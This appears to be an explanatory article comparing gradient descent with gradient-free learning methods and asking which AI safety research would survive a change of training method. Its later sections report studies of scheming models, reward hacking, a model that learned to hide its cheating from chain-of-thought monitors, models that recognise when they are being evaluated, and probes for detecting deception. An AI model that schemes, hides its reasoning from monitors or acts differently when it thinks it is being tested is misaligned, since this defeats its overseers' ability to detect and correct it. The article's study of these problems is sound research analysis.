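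A rule that reproduces backpropagation's gradient will also need about as much data. It addresses the objection that backpropagation is biologically implausible, but not the other objections to gradient descent. An engineer with ordinary processors therefore has little reason to use it, especially since Gower's training steps take about 16 times as much GPU compute as backpropagation's.

### The case for analogue hardware

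The extra computation comes from simulating the settling process step by step. A physical system, such as a hanging chain, settles without any calculation. In an analogue chip called a crossbar, the weights are electrical conductances. Applying 0.2 volts to a conductance of 3 millisiemens produces a current of 0.6 milliamps, and currents that meet in a wire add up. The chip thus multiplies and sums in one step, with no separate processor and memory.

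Backpropagation is poorly suited to analogue chips because it needs either a conversion between analogue and digital signals at every layer or a digital model of the chip to run the backward pass. Equilibrium propagation can use the chip's physics to compute both the network's output and its weight updates. Direct feedback alignment suits optical hardware because light scattering through a material can perform the method's multiplication by a fixed random matrix.

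Al Mubasher and Awad argue that backpropagation is dominant partly because of the available hardware. Graphics processors are very good at the large batches of dense matrix arithmetic that backpropagation requires, and poor at scattered local updates. This is a fair point about the record so far, and suitable hardware could change which rule is most efficient.

A generator trained by backpropagation can also run as a settling system without retraining, and in Gower's simulations this changed the FID by less than 0.04. A company could therefore take the less ambitious option of training on ordinary processors and using analogue chips only to generate images. Image generation may account for most of the energy a widely used model consumes.

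So far, researchers have used equilibrium propagation and its variants to train only very small physical systems, including networks of resistors and springs. Kerjan and colleagues at the chip company Rain AI ran their ImageNet experiment on GPUs and say it is unclear whether hardware could run predictive coding networks efficiently. Gower's experiments were also digital and free of noise. On a real chip, the backward connections would have to match the forward ones, and if the two drifted apart, the system might no longer settle towards the minimum of any energy function. Manufacturers would then face the same matching problem that made backpropagation look implausible in the brain.

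## The record since 2012 compared, and explanations for it

None of the eight approaches has replaced gradient descent in large AI systems, but they have fallen short in different ways. The table shows where each stood in late November 2026.

| Approach | What it learns | What guides the search | Gradient-trained part | Best result against deep learning | Largest scale | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
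| Bayesian program learning | A program for each handwritten character | Probability and a hand-written search | No neural network, but gradients fit the curves | 3.3% error; convolutional network 13.5% | About 19,000 background drawings | Networks have caught up on classification |
| DreamCoder | Programs and a library of routines | Program length and a network's suggestions | The network that suggests routines | Main rival was not a neural network: 84.3% of text-editing tasks against 82.4% | Five days on 64 processors | Successors add language models |
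| Program search on ARC | A program for each puzzle | Fit to the examples, and brevity | None in AlexNot; a language model in most others | AlexNot 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2; CompressARC about 4%; best commercial models about 95% | 120 puzzles, 30 seconds each | No public score from Ndea |
| Evolution strategies | Network weights | Scores of randomly altered copies | Pretraining, in every large model | 35% on Countdown; GRPO 23% | 14 billion weights | A realistic option for fine-tuning |
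| Evolved programs and written weights | Programs, or a network's weights | An exact scorer, or a language model's reasoning | The language model that proposes changes | Written Go network beat one trained on 20 million games | 27 billion weights, a few of them edited | Google uses AlphaEvolve; writing weights is experimental |
| Vicarious and Numenta | Outlines, rules or maps of objects | Message passing, or counts of evidence | No deep learning in the RCN or Monty | Monty 50% after one view of each object; transformer trained from scratch 30% | 77 objects (Monty) | Vicarious sold; a nonprofit continues Monty |
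| Active inference (AXIOM) | Models of objects, motions and events | Exact probability updates | None | 190 points in the game Gold; DreamerV3 −21 | Ten simple games | VERSES ended its research; the code is public |
| Local learning rules | Network weights | Local signals, often close to the gradient | None with equilibrium propagation; blocks of layers in some others | 13.23% error on ImageNet; backpropagation 12.20% | 50 million weights | Active research, but no competitive language model |

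### What the cases have in common

The two largest networks in the table had already been trained by backpropagation before another method changed them. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes the one with 27 billion weights, a language model that edited some of its own weights. In eight reported sessions it submitted three edits, and the best raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

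As in Kundu's replication, the MIT team's edits barely helped a model that rarely got stuck repeating itself. The model's mathematics score rose from 6.8% to 7.7%, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The largest network in the table that learned everything without ordinary backpropagation has 50 million weights.

The clearest wins came with little data and in narrow domains, where people knew a lot about how the data arise and could build that knowledge in. Bayesian Program Learning started with strokes, Monty with rigid three-dimensional shapes, and AXIOM with smoothly moving objects. Built-in knowledge replaces some of the data a method would otherwise need, so these wins are better evidence for the value of that knowledge than for learning without gradients. Evolution strategies and most local rules build in nothing about the task beyond what the network's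 design contains, and they haven't been shown to reduce the data needed by a large, consistent amount.

Many of the tests came from the people whose methods did well on them. Lake and his colleagues made Omniglot, VERSES designed Gameworld 10k and Numenta wrote its own anomaly benchmark. But designing a test doesn't guarantee that your preferred method will do best on it. Chollet designed ARC, and neural networks solved nearly all its puzzles. Other results don't depend on a test made by the method's developers. DreamCoder was tested on competition problems and equilibrium propagation on ImageNet, and anyone can check that AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithm works with 48 multiplications.

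The alternatives usually lost their lead once researchers tried large networks on the same test. Bayesian Program Learning kept its lead on Omniglot for about six years. Hand-written program search led on ARC in 2020 but had fallen behind by 2024. AXIOM and Monty still hold their leads, but both results date only from 2025.

Many researchers responded by adding trained networks to their systems, and Numenta went further by adopting backpropagation. Ndea is the main exception, because it first planned a hybrid but now describes its method as an alternative to deep learning.

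### The bitter lesson

In the best-known explanation, *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that can take advantage of more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which makes it worthwhile to build in what they know. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, computation gets much cheaper, and a more general method overtakes theirs. In chess, most researchers were trying to use human understanding of the game when a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997.

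If Sutton is right, systems with hand-built structure should lead early and lose later, as they did on Omniglot and ARC. It's harder to say what would count against him, because he sets no date for the "long run". AXIOM's remaining lead in a game like Gold therefore doesn't refute him.

His argument also doesn't favour gradient descent specifically. He says two methods can scale without limit, search and learning, and the 1997 chess program used little learning. The methods that won an early speech recognition contest used hidden Markov models, which are explicit probability models. By his argument, program search should also do well, since it can use any amount of computation.

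Program search can use more computation but improves little with it, because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. With 20 possible operations at each step, a computer a million times as fast could search programs fewer than five steps longer in the same time. A better library helps far more, as DreamCoder showed. A method therefore has to improve quickly as computation grows, not just be able to use it.

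The bitter lesson explains fairly well why hand-built structure lost, but not why gradient descent beat other general ways of training the same networks. Evolution strategies, for example, are general, contain almost no human knowledge and split easily across processors, yet they still need far more compute than backpropagation for pretraining.

### The hardware lottery

A second possibility is that gradient descent won because it happened to suit the available machines. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it fits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning, which needs large matrix multiplications. Ordinary processors were badly suited to these, but graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, handled them well. In 2012 Google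 used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

A successful method then attracts hardware that suits it. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and says that it pays for itself only if it stays in use for more than three years. Few companies will take that risk for a learning rule that no product uses yet. This is an obstacle for equilibrium propagation, whose main practical attraction depends on analogue chips that nobody has yet built at a useful size.

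EGGROLL is the best evidence for Hooker's view among the eight cases. Ordinary evolution strategies spend most of their time moving data, because the processor fetches each altered weight from memory and uses it in just one multiplication. With EGGROLL's simpler noise, Sarkar and colleagues reached up to 91% of the speed of only running the model. Ordinary evolution strategies had looked far worse largely because they didn't suit the chip.

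Even after that improvement, EGGROLL needed far more computation than backpropagation in its pretraining test, so poorly matched hardware can't be the whole explanation.

The history of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules, also weakens Hooker's argument somewhat. Symbolic AI lost its dominant position even though it had favourable tools for decades. Lisp and Prolog, the field's main programming languages until the mid-1990s, were far better suited to logic than to neural networks, and by Hooker's own account the same was true of most of the special machines of the 1980s. Program search today runs well on ordinary processors, which are cheap and plentiful, so its supporters can't easily claim that they lacked machines.

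The hardware lottery can also disadvantage neural networks trained by gradient descent. Hooker's modern example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips tuned for transformers will hold back text diffusion, another way of generating language.

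Cause and effect are also hard to separate. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that the dominant approach shapes the design of new hardware, so today's chips are partly a result of deep learning's success. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to test whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines.

### The advantage of exact gradients

The third explanation is that backpropagation computes the exact gradient for a batch of examples with as much computation as a few forward passes, however many weights the network has. Methods without it need more computation to get worse information, and for evolution strategies the computation needed for an accurate estimate grows with the number of weights.

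If this disadvantage is decisive, the gap should grow with the number of weights that matter, and methods that recover the gradient with little computation should do best. This fits well with the cases where researchers kept the network and changed only how it was trained. Evolution needs only small populations for fine-tuning, where few directions in weight space seem to matter, but enormous ones for pretraining. The local learning rules that do best on ImageNet stay close to the true gradient. Evolution is most useful where there is no gradient to follow, as in AlphaEvolve's search through program code.

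Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning fits less neatly. GRPO uses backpropagation, but its gradient is still an estimate that depends on which answers the model happened to write. Backpropagation also takes memory. Sarkar and colleagues couldn't run GRPO on their model with 14 billion weights because the Adam optimiser needed too much. They trained the model with EGGROLL instead, on 32 GPUs for 12 hours, and its accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 13% to 30%.

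Efficient gradient computation also can't be a sufficient explanation, since it was available for neural networks in 1986 and they still performed worse than other methods for another quarter of a century. It saves little computation in a small network, and the saving matters only when there is enough data and computing power to train a large one. It also doesn't explain why the trained network does well on new problems.

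Together, the bitter lesson and the cost argument explain more of the table than either does alone. Because gradients take little computation, researchers could fit billions of weights instead of specifying structure by hand, which let learning benefit as computation became cheaper. Hardware probably affected when deep learning won and by how much, but the evidence that it made the wrong method win is weak.

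### Money, researchers and the years before 2012

Supporters of the alternatives reply that their methods never competed on equal terms, because deep learning got most of the money and people. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) provides some support. It analysed preprints up to August 2020 and found that 94% of the AI papers dated from after 2012. Topics associated with symbolic methods had lost share, and the variety of topics had stopped growing. Companies concentrated on deep learning more than universities did, and companies' papers were more influential.

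A method can also stay dominant without being the best. Klinger and colleagues cite economic models in which each researcher gains by joining the main approach, even though the field would benefit if some worked on alternatives. Skills, software and chips then accumulate around the main approach and make it even more attractive.

But their study counts papers rather than money, and some of the financial figures for individual companies don't support the argument. Hooker cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost more than $12 million. Vicarious raised about 20 times that amount, and VERSES lost about twice the GPT-3 estimate in nine months of 2025. The estimate excludes salaries and earlier experiments, so both companies may still have had less than OpenAI, but some alternatives had enough money for a serious test on harder problems. Evolution strategies and AlphaEvolve also had backing from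 leading laboratories. The argument is strongest for program search without neural networks, where AlexNot is the work of two people.

The money also followed results, at least in part. AlexNot's namesake had three authors and won before the boom began.

That history is the best argument for patience with the alternatives. Hooker calls the years before 2012 neural networks' "lost decades", because most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989. Tenenbaum, who helped create Bayesian Program Learning, said in a 2017 interview that he hoped his work might follow the path of backpropagation, though it "might take another couple decades" (quoted in Klinger et al.).

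The precedent of neural networks shows that a method can look like a failure for a long time and then succeed. It doesn't help much in predicting which methods will, because most ideas that fail for decades never recover, and few people write their history. The precedent is more persuasive when a method's supporters can name what is missing. Neural networks lacked data and fast parallel processors, and improved dramatically once they had both. Equilibrium propagation is in a similar position because it lacks suitable chips. Program search mainly needs a new idea, an efficient way to tell which change to a program will help, and cheaper computers won't necessarily provide it.

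### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would give both methods the same total computation. For a pretrained network, that total would include pretraining, divided among the tasks the network later serves. A single ratio can be badly misleading, as Monty's comparison with a pretrained transformer showed. Testing each method with several amounts of computation, rather than one small amount, would also show whether an early lead lasts as computation increases.

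Prior knowledge is harder to equalise. AXIOM has built-in assumptions about how objects behave, and a pretrained language model has been trained on a vast amount of human writing. One solution is to give a neural network the same objects and assumptions as the system it is compared with, in a form it can use, and train it from scratch. Another is to add knowledge to each system in stages and measure how much each addition helps.

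Someone with no stake in the result should set the test, keep the problems hidden, and give both teams equal time to tune their methods. ARC's private contest comes close, although it doesn't limit how much training teams do beforehand. Equal tuning time matters because a method can beat a poorly tuned baseline without being better, as may have happened when evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning on Countdown.

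Kaya and Hashemi's comparison of two evolution strategies, LOO-ROLL and EGGROLL, is a good example to follow for the statistics. In 14 settings with equal running time, they found 11 significant improvements, nine of which remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Equilibrium propagation on ImageNet comes closest of the eight cases to a fair comparison with backpropagation. The two methods trained the same network on the same public images, so neither had extra knowledge. But equilibrium propagation used more computation, because the network needs additional steps to settle.

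## Which safety research depends on gradient descent

If one of these methods replaced gradient descent, some AI safety research would have to start again, while some could continue almost unchanged. Some safety methods compute gradients, and some safety arguments are about what gradient training tends to produce. Other research needs a neural network, or reasoning written out in words, but would work however developers trained the system. The rest applies to any system that people can test or describe mathematically.

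A thought experiment separates these cases by changing how developers make a transformer language model. First, they train it with evolution strategies, assuming they have enough computing power. Second, they train the same network with a rule that approximates the gradient, such as equilibrium propagation. Third, they replace the network with a program found by search. The table gives the likely result of each change for each kind of research.

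| Research | Evolution strategies | Rule close to the gradient | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes gradients | Still works on the finished network; methods that steer training need a substitute | Works with small changes | Mostly fails |
| Makes claims about gradient training | Uncertain | Probably holds | Needs new arguments |
| Needs a network or written reasoning | Works, though the network's insides may differ | Works | Fails, but people may be able to read the program |
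| Needs neither | Works | Works | Works |

### Methods that compute gradients

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. If it scores two answers 2 and 1, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Developers adjust the reward model by gradient descent until its predictions fit the comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

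Training a language model against a reward model requires only a score, so evolution strategies could do it. They have already trained language models on Countdown, where answers are checked automatically. Reward hacking would still be a risk, because the reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want.

Influence functions estimate which training examples were responsible for something a model does. The two-weight model from the first section shows the basic idea. On its training example, the slopes were 12 for w₁ and 4 for w₂. Suppose we care about a new input of 1, for which the right answer is 2. The model's output is 3, the loss is 0.5, and the slopes are 3 and 1. Multiplying matching slopes and adding gives

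12 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 40

A training step of size 0.001 on the old example should therefore lower the loss on the new one by about 0.04, and it actually falls by 0.039. Influence functions refine this estimate by accounting for the curvature of the loss and the effect of the other training data. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

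A network trained by evolution strategies is still differentiable, so a researcher could do the same calculation on it. The result would be harder to interpret, because it would predict the effect of a gradient step on the old example, but training would have included no such step, and most of the distance the weights had moved would be due to random drift.

Attribution methods depend less on gradient descent, because they examine only the finished network and need no information about how its weights were found. They estimate how much each internal part contributed to an output, often by multiplying the part's activity by the slope of the output with respect to it. In the two-weight model, h is 2 and the slope of y with respect to h is 3, so the method attributes all 6 units of output to h. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts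 of a language model with a more readable approximation, then used slopes to map how the model gets from a prompt to its next word.

Gradient routing is at the other extreme because it works during training. Developers decide which weights each kind of data may change, and block that data's gradient from all the others. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues used a version of it to confine knowledge of biology to a few weights in a small language model trained on Wikipedia, then removed those weights. Restoring the knowledge by further training took seven times as many steps as after a standard method of making models forget.

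Evolution strategies have no gradient to block. Developers could try adding noise only to the permitted weights when they score that kind of data, but someone would have to test whether this confines the knowledge as well as blocking gradients does. The method is easy to adapt to a local learning rule, because developers can switch off updates to individual connections.

Nearly all of these methods fail on a learned program. The slope of an if-statement's output is usually zero (see the first section), so it doesn't show which line mattered. A researcher would have to change lines and rerun the program, which is ordinary debugging.

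### Arguments about what gradient training produces

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is a clear example of a safety argument built on a particular update rule. Many people had assumed that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. Turner replied that in policy-gradient methods, reward only sets how strongly an update reinforces what the agent has just done:

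change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of ln(probability of the action taken)

Suppose a robot is equally likely to put a piece of rubbish in the bin or leave it, and has one adjustable preference for each action. The robot bins the rubbish and receives a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the preference for binning rises by 0.5 and the preference for leaving it falls by 0.5, so the probability of binning rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the action. Turner expects this computation to be mostly about rubbish, so training would produce a robot that cares about rubbish more than about its reward signal.

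He limits the argument to methods that learn actions directly, and agrees that an idealised agent that plans to maximise predicted reward would pursue reward. In 2025 he also conceded that he had not understood in 2022 how pretraining affects the argument. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could reinforce thoughts about them from the start. Critics think these exceptions cover most of the systems that matter, since people and capable AI agents plan.

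Evolution strategies also use reward only as a multiplier, in this case on random changes to the weights. But the update doesn't reinforce particular actions, so Turner's account of how an agent's values form would need a new argument even if its conclusion still held. The account still applies to learning rules whose updates are close to the gradient.

Replacing the network with a learned program could reverse the conclusion that reward is not a target. Reward is a target in WorldCoder and AXIOM because their designers built them to plan by predicting it.

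The debate about scheming also depends on how training selects among solutions. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme. One of the arguments he considered, the counting argument, is that far more goals would give a model a reason to scheme than would match what its developers intended.

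Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on other data than succeed. Trained networks usually generalise anyway, so we learn little from counting possibilities unless we know how likely training is to produce each one.

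### Measuring how much room a solution takes up

Singular learning theory is an attempt to supply those probabilities. It concerns the volume of weight settings whose loss is close to the minimum, and how quickly that volume shrinks as the allowed gap from the minimum narrows, according to a comment on beren's *thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works*.

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so dividing ε by 10,000 makes this range 100 times narrower. If the loss is w⁴, the range becomes only 10 times narrower. The width of the range is proportional to ε^½ in the first case and ε^¼ in the second, and the exponents ½ and ¼ are called learning coefficients. A solution with a lower coefficient keeps more low-loss volume around it as ε shrinks, which makes it more probable under Bayesian learning.

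*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes this coefficient as a measure of a network's complexity. Researchers in developmental interpretability measure it repeatedly during training, hoping to detect when a network acquires a new ability or changes how it works. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked it in small transformers and found that its changes marked distinct stages of learning.

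The theory is about Bayesian learning, so it doesn't require gradient descent. Applying it to today's models requires assuming that gradient descent tends to end up where a Bayesian learner would. This assumption can be tested, and the tests are also relevant to the argument about counting.

### Experiments on whether the optimiser matters

Many researchers attribute the success of large networks to an "implicit bias" in gradient training towards solutions that generalise. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys research on this bias. The alternative explanation is that generalisation comes mostly from the network's structure. On this view, most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise, so any optimiser that finds one will probably do well.

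In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two explanations directly. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary kind that uses random batches of data, to train a network with two hidden layers to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained it on 10,000 images, repeated this a million times from different starting weights, and recorded how the network labelled the same 100 test images each time. They then estimated how often randomly chosen weights that fit the training data would give each labelling.

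There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 images, or about 10³⁰. A labelling picked at random would contain about 50 mistakes, and would have three or fewer less than once in 10²⁴ tries. Yet SGD averaged 1.88 mistakes and random weights 1.61. The same labellings also tended to be likely under both methods. The 913 labellings that both found accounted for 97.7% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the results from random weights. Mingard and colleagues also found strong agreement when they used other optimisers and types of network, including one that classified film reviews.

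This supports Belrose and Pope's point, because counting labellings gives a very wrong prediction and weighting them by volume gives a good one. The experiment has three limits. Every task had only two classes, the test sets had 50 or 100 items, and the experiment used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, instead of drawing random weights until some fitted.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a "guess and check" method that picks every weight at random between −1 and 1, tests the network on the training images, and starts again unless it gets them all right. They used a small image network with over 10,000 weights, two classes of image at a time, and between 2 and 32 training images. The training sets had to be this small because random labels would match 32 correct ones only once in about four billion attempts.

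The guessed networks did about as well on 10,000 test images as networks trained by SGD, even though the same architecture can fit the training images and get every test image wrong. However, Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar training losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights, and say that SGD would do much better without this grouping. They also tried other gradient-free searches on somewhat larger training sets and found that these generalised about as well as SGD, but they note that this doesn't directly support the claim about volume.

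*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found a flaw in the comparison between SGD and guessing. Starting SGD from weights between −1 and 1 gives the network very large outputs, so once it classifies the training images correctly, the gradients almost vanish and learning stops. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy from this starting point, against 82.8% for guessing. A standard starting point raised SGD to 96.3% and left guessing unaffected. Making the network wider helped only SGD, while making it deeper hurt both.

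*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) gives theoretical support for the result on width. It proves that, for simple models that multiply matrices together, guess and check generalises worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

The amount of data explains much of the disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from statistical physics to estimate the accuracy of typical random networks without waiting for lucky guesses. Their networks had at least 76,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The results for their basic network on ten classes of handwritten digits were:

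| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | SGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 points |

The gap also usually shrank with more data for their other networks and for pictures of clothing, which would fit with Mingard's near-equality at 10,000 images. But the size of the gap depends on the version of gradient descent. When Pakman and colleagues used all 600 images in each step instead of small batches, gradient descent reached 88.5% and the gap doubled to 13.5 points. Networks limited to two values per weight are also unusual. Estimating a single result took up to 645 hours on several graphics processors, so nobody can yet make such an estimate for a language model.

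Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, explain mathematically why random networks can generalise at all. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, and we pick at random among all the networks of width W and depth D that fit. With n training examples, the chance of an error on a new input is at most roughly

w × d × W × D / n

ignoring constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the top of the fraction is 300,000, although the large network has about nine million weights. The reason is that a small network can sit inside a large one in an enormous number of ways, so simple solutions take up a lot of room. Madhow and Wang don't offer this as a training method, since nobody could carry out the random choice.

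Evolution strategies are far closer to gradient descent than random guessing is. If guessing finds functions similar to those gradient descent finds when data are plentiful, a network pretrained by evolution strategies would probably generalise similarly to one trained by gradient descent. This should be even more likely for a rule like equilibrium propagation, whose updates can be almost identical to backpropagation's.

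None of this settles the question about scheming, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. A schemer would behave well on ordinary tests and differ only in situations that training didn't cover. The optimiser may matter more in those situations, as it did for the untrained abilities in the fine-tuning experiments by Abdi, Hoy and their colleagues.

### Methods that need a network or written reasoning

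A probe is a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity. Suppose two units have average activities of (1, 3) when a model answers honestly and (3, 2) when it deceives. Subtracting the honest averages from the deceptive ones gives (2, −1), so the probe's score is twice the first activity minus the second. The midpoint between the averages scores 1.5, and the probe classifies answers that score higher as deceptive. A new answer with activities of (2.8, 2.4) scores 3.2, well above that threshold.

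Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research tested probes like this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. Such a probe needs examples of honest and deceptive behaviour and access to the network's activity, but it doesn't depend on how the network learned.

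Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions without labelled examples, by re-expressing a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders are themselves small networks trained by gradient descent, but the network under study can be trained another way or not trained at all. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) shows that the features of an untrained network can score about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as those of a trained one, so the scores may be poor evidence of what a network has learned.

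A method that can be applied to an evolved network may not be equally useful there. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues (2025) examined small networks that draw pictures, which had evolved on a website where visitors kept choosing images they liked. They then used SGD to train networks to draw the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the networks were very different internally. In an evolved network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth, while similar changes in the SGD version tended to jumble the picture.

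This would help anyone trying to interpret evolved systems, but the cause may be the visitors' open-ended choices rather than evolution itself. Evolution strategies that optimize a fixed score could produce the same jumble as SGD, and the random drift in their weights might make it worse.

Chain-of-thought monitoring relies on language. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check it for signs of bad intentions. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and dozens of co-authors from several companies and institutes argued in 2025 that this is a valuable but fragile opportunity. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had just shown that a model penalised for writing about cheating on programming tasks learned to cheat without mentioning it.

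Evolution strategies could produce the same concealment, because they would also favour models that avoid the penalty. The danger here comes from what developers reward, whichever optimiser they use.

A learned program has no hidden units to probe and no chain of thought to monitor. People can read it if it is short, though some of DreamCoder's routines were not easy to read. When a language model proposes the programs, as in AlphaEvolve and WorldCoder, researchers can still probe and monitor the model. That would help them examine how a program was produced, but they would have to check the program itself separately.

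### Methods that need neither

Behavioural evaluations, the most widely used safety tests, depend only on a system's inputs and outputs, so the statistics are the same for a transformer and a Lisp program. If either does nothing dangerous in 300 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that it acts dangerously in fewer than about 1% of cases like those tested, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

Test results are only a guide to cases like those tested, and a model that can recognise a test might behave differently in real use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could often tell a test from real use, though less reliably than people could. This worry applies to any system that has enough knowledge of the world to recognise a test, but hardly at all to one whose knowledge is limited to coloured grids.

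Formal verification proves that a model's output stays within certain bounds for every input in a given range. For example, it can prove that the two-weight model's output lies between 5.7 and 6.3 for any input between 1.9 and 2.1, which no number of trials could establish as firmly. In large networks, such bounds become loose or very slow to compute, however the networks were trained. Short programs are often easier to verify, which is one attraction of the proposals known as guaranteed safe AI.

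Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what any goal-directed system must be like. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which an outsider can recover by observing the agent's choices. The proof doesn't involve neural networks or training, so the result is general, but it holds only under idealised assumptions about the environment and doesn't show where to find the model inside a particular system.

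### Rules based on training compute

Governments have also made an assumption about training methods. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers). California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

A common estimate for a transformer is six operations per weight for every token of training text, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. The largest of Meta's Llama 3 models has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

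6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

This is above the European threshold and below California's.

The thresholds work only if dangerous capabilities require large training runs, which has been roughly true of gradient descent but may not be true of other methods. Pretraining with evolution strategies takes so much more computation that a fairly weak model could exceed a threshold. DreamCoder's most computationally intensive experiment, by contrast, ran for five days on 64 processors. If each did 100 billion operations a second, the total was about 3 × 10¹⁸, over three million times below the European threshold. DreamCoder wasn't dangerous, but if a later program-search system became dangerous with a few thousand times as much computation, it would still fall below the threshold.

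A smaller gap is that the European definition, read literally, would exclude most of the computation behind Sarkar and colleagues' 8-bit model because it is integer arithmetic. California's law counts integer operations too. The EU can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, so regulators could still respond once they noticed the problem.

Most current hybrids pose less of a problem because the language model that proposes programs for a system like AlphaEvolve has usually gone through a large training run, which the thresholds already cover.

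### Christiano's case for studying present methods

Safety researchers have argued for a decade about how much to invest in methods that might be replaced. In November 2016 the safety researcher Paul Christiano made the case for working on "prosaic" AI, systems that match human abilities without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He expected developers to train such systems by reinforcement learning.

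Christiano gave prosaic AI at least a 10% chance, which he thought was enough to make it the main focus of alignment research. Researchers could start at once because they already had concrete methods to study. Powerful AI was also more likely to use existing methods if it came soon, and he guessed that an hour of safety work was about ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years. He expected even a system based on new ideas to use many of the same techniques and share some of their problems.

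The main opposition came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which doubted that anyone could make prosaic AI safe without a much deeper theory of intelligence. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records his view that the problem is easier than MIRI believes. Some MIRI researchers did work on machine learning, but they required solutions to also apply to systems far more capable than today's, and rejected any that depend on the system failing to discover a particular fact or strategy (Taylor et al., 2016).

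That condition concerns what a system can do, so a safety method could fail it even if developers didn't change how they train models. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who draws on neuroscience, raises a more relevant objection in his 2025 series *Foom & Doom*. He predicts that a different, more brain-like kind of AI will overtake language models. He thinks language models behave fairly well largely because they learn by imitating human writing, and that the later systems will lack this advantage. Safety work that relies on this advantage would then fail when it was most needed.

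Christiano's bet has been right so far. Leading systems still use neural networks, gradient descent and reinforcement learning, and they gained most of their present abilities without the new theory MIRI wanted. His expectation about shared techniques also holds for most of the alternatives described here, since evolution strategies and local rules still use a neural network, and most successful program-search systems still use a language model. Byrnes's objection would apply most strongly to a system like the one Ndea hopes to build, if no pretrained model guided its search. Evaluations and formal proofs would still apply to that system, but probes, chain-of-thought monitoring and most of what researchers have learned about how gradient training tends to behave would not.

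## Safety problems and advantages of systems learned without gradients

Many safety problems come from selecting systems for a high score, whether or not a gradient guides the selection. Evolution provides some of the clearest examples of specification gaming, which means exploiting a flawed score and includes reward hacking. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures.

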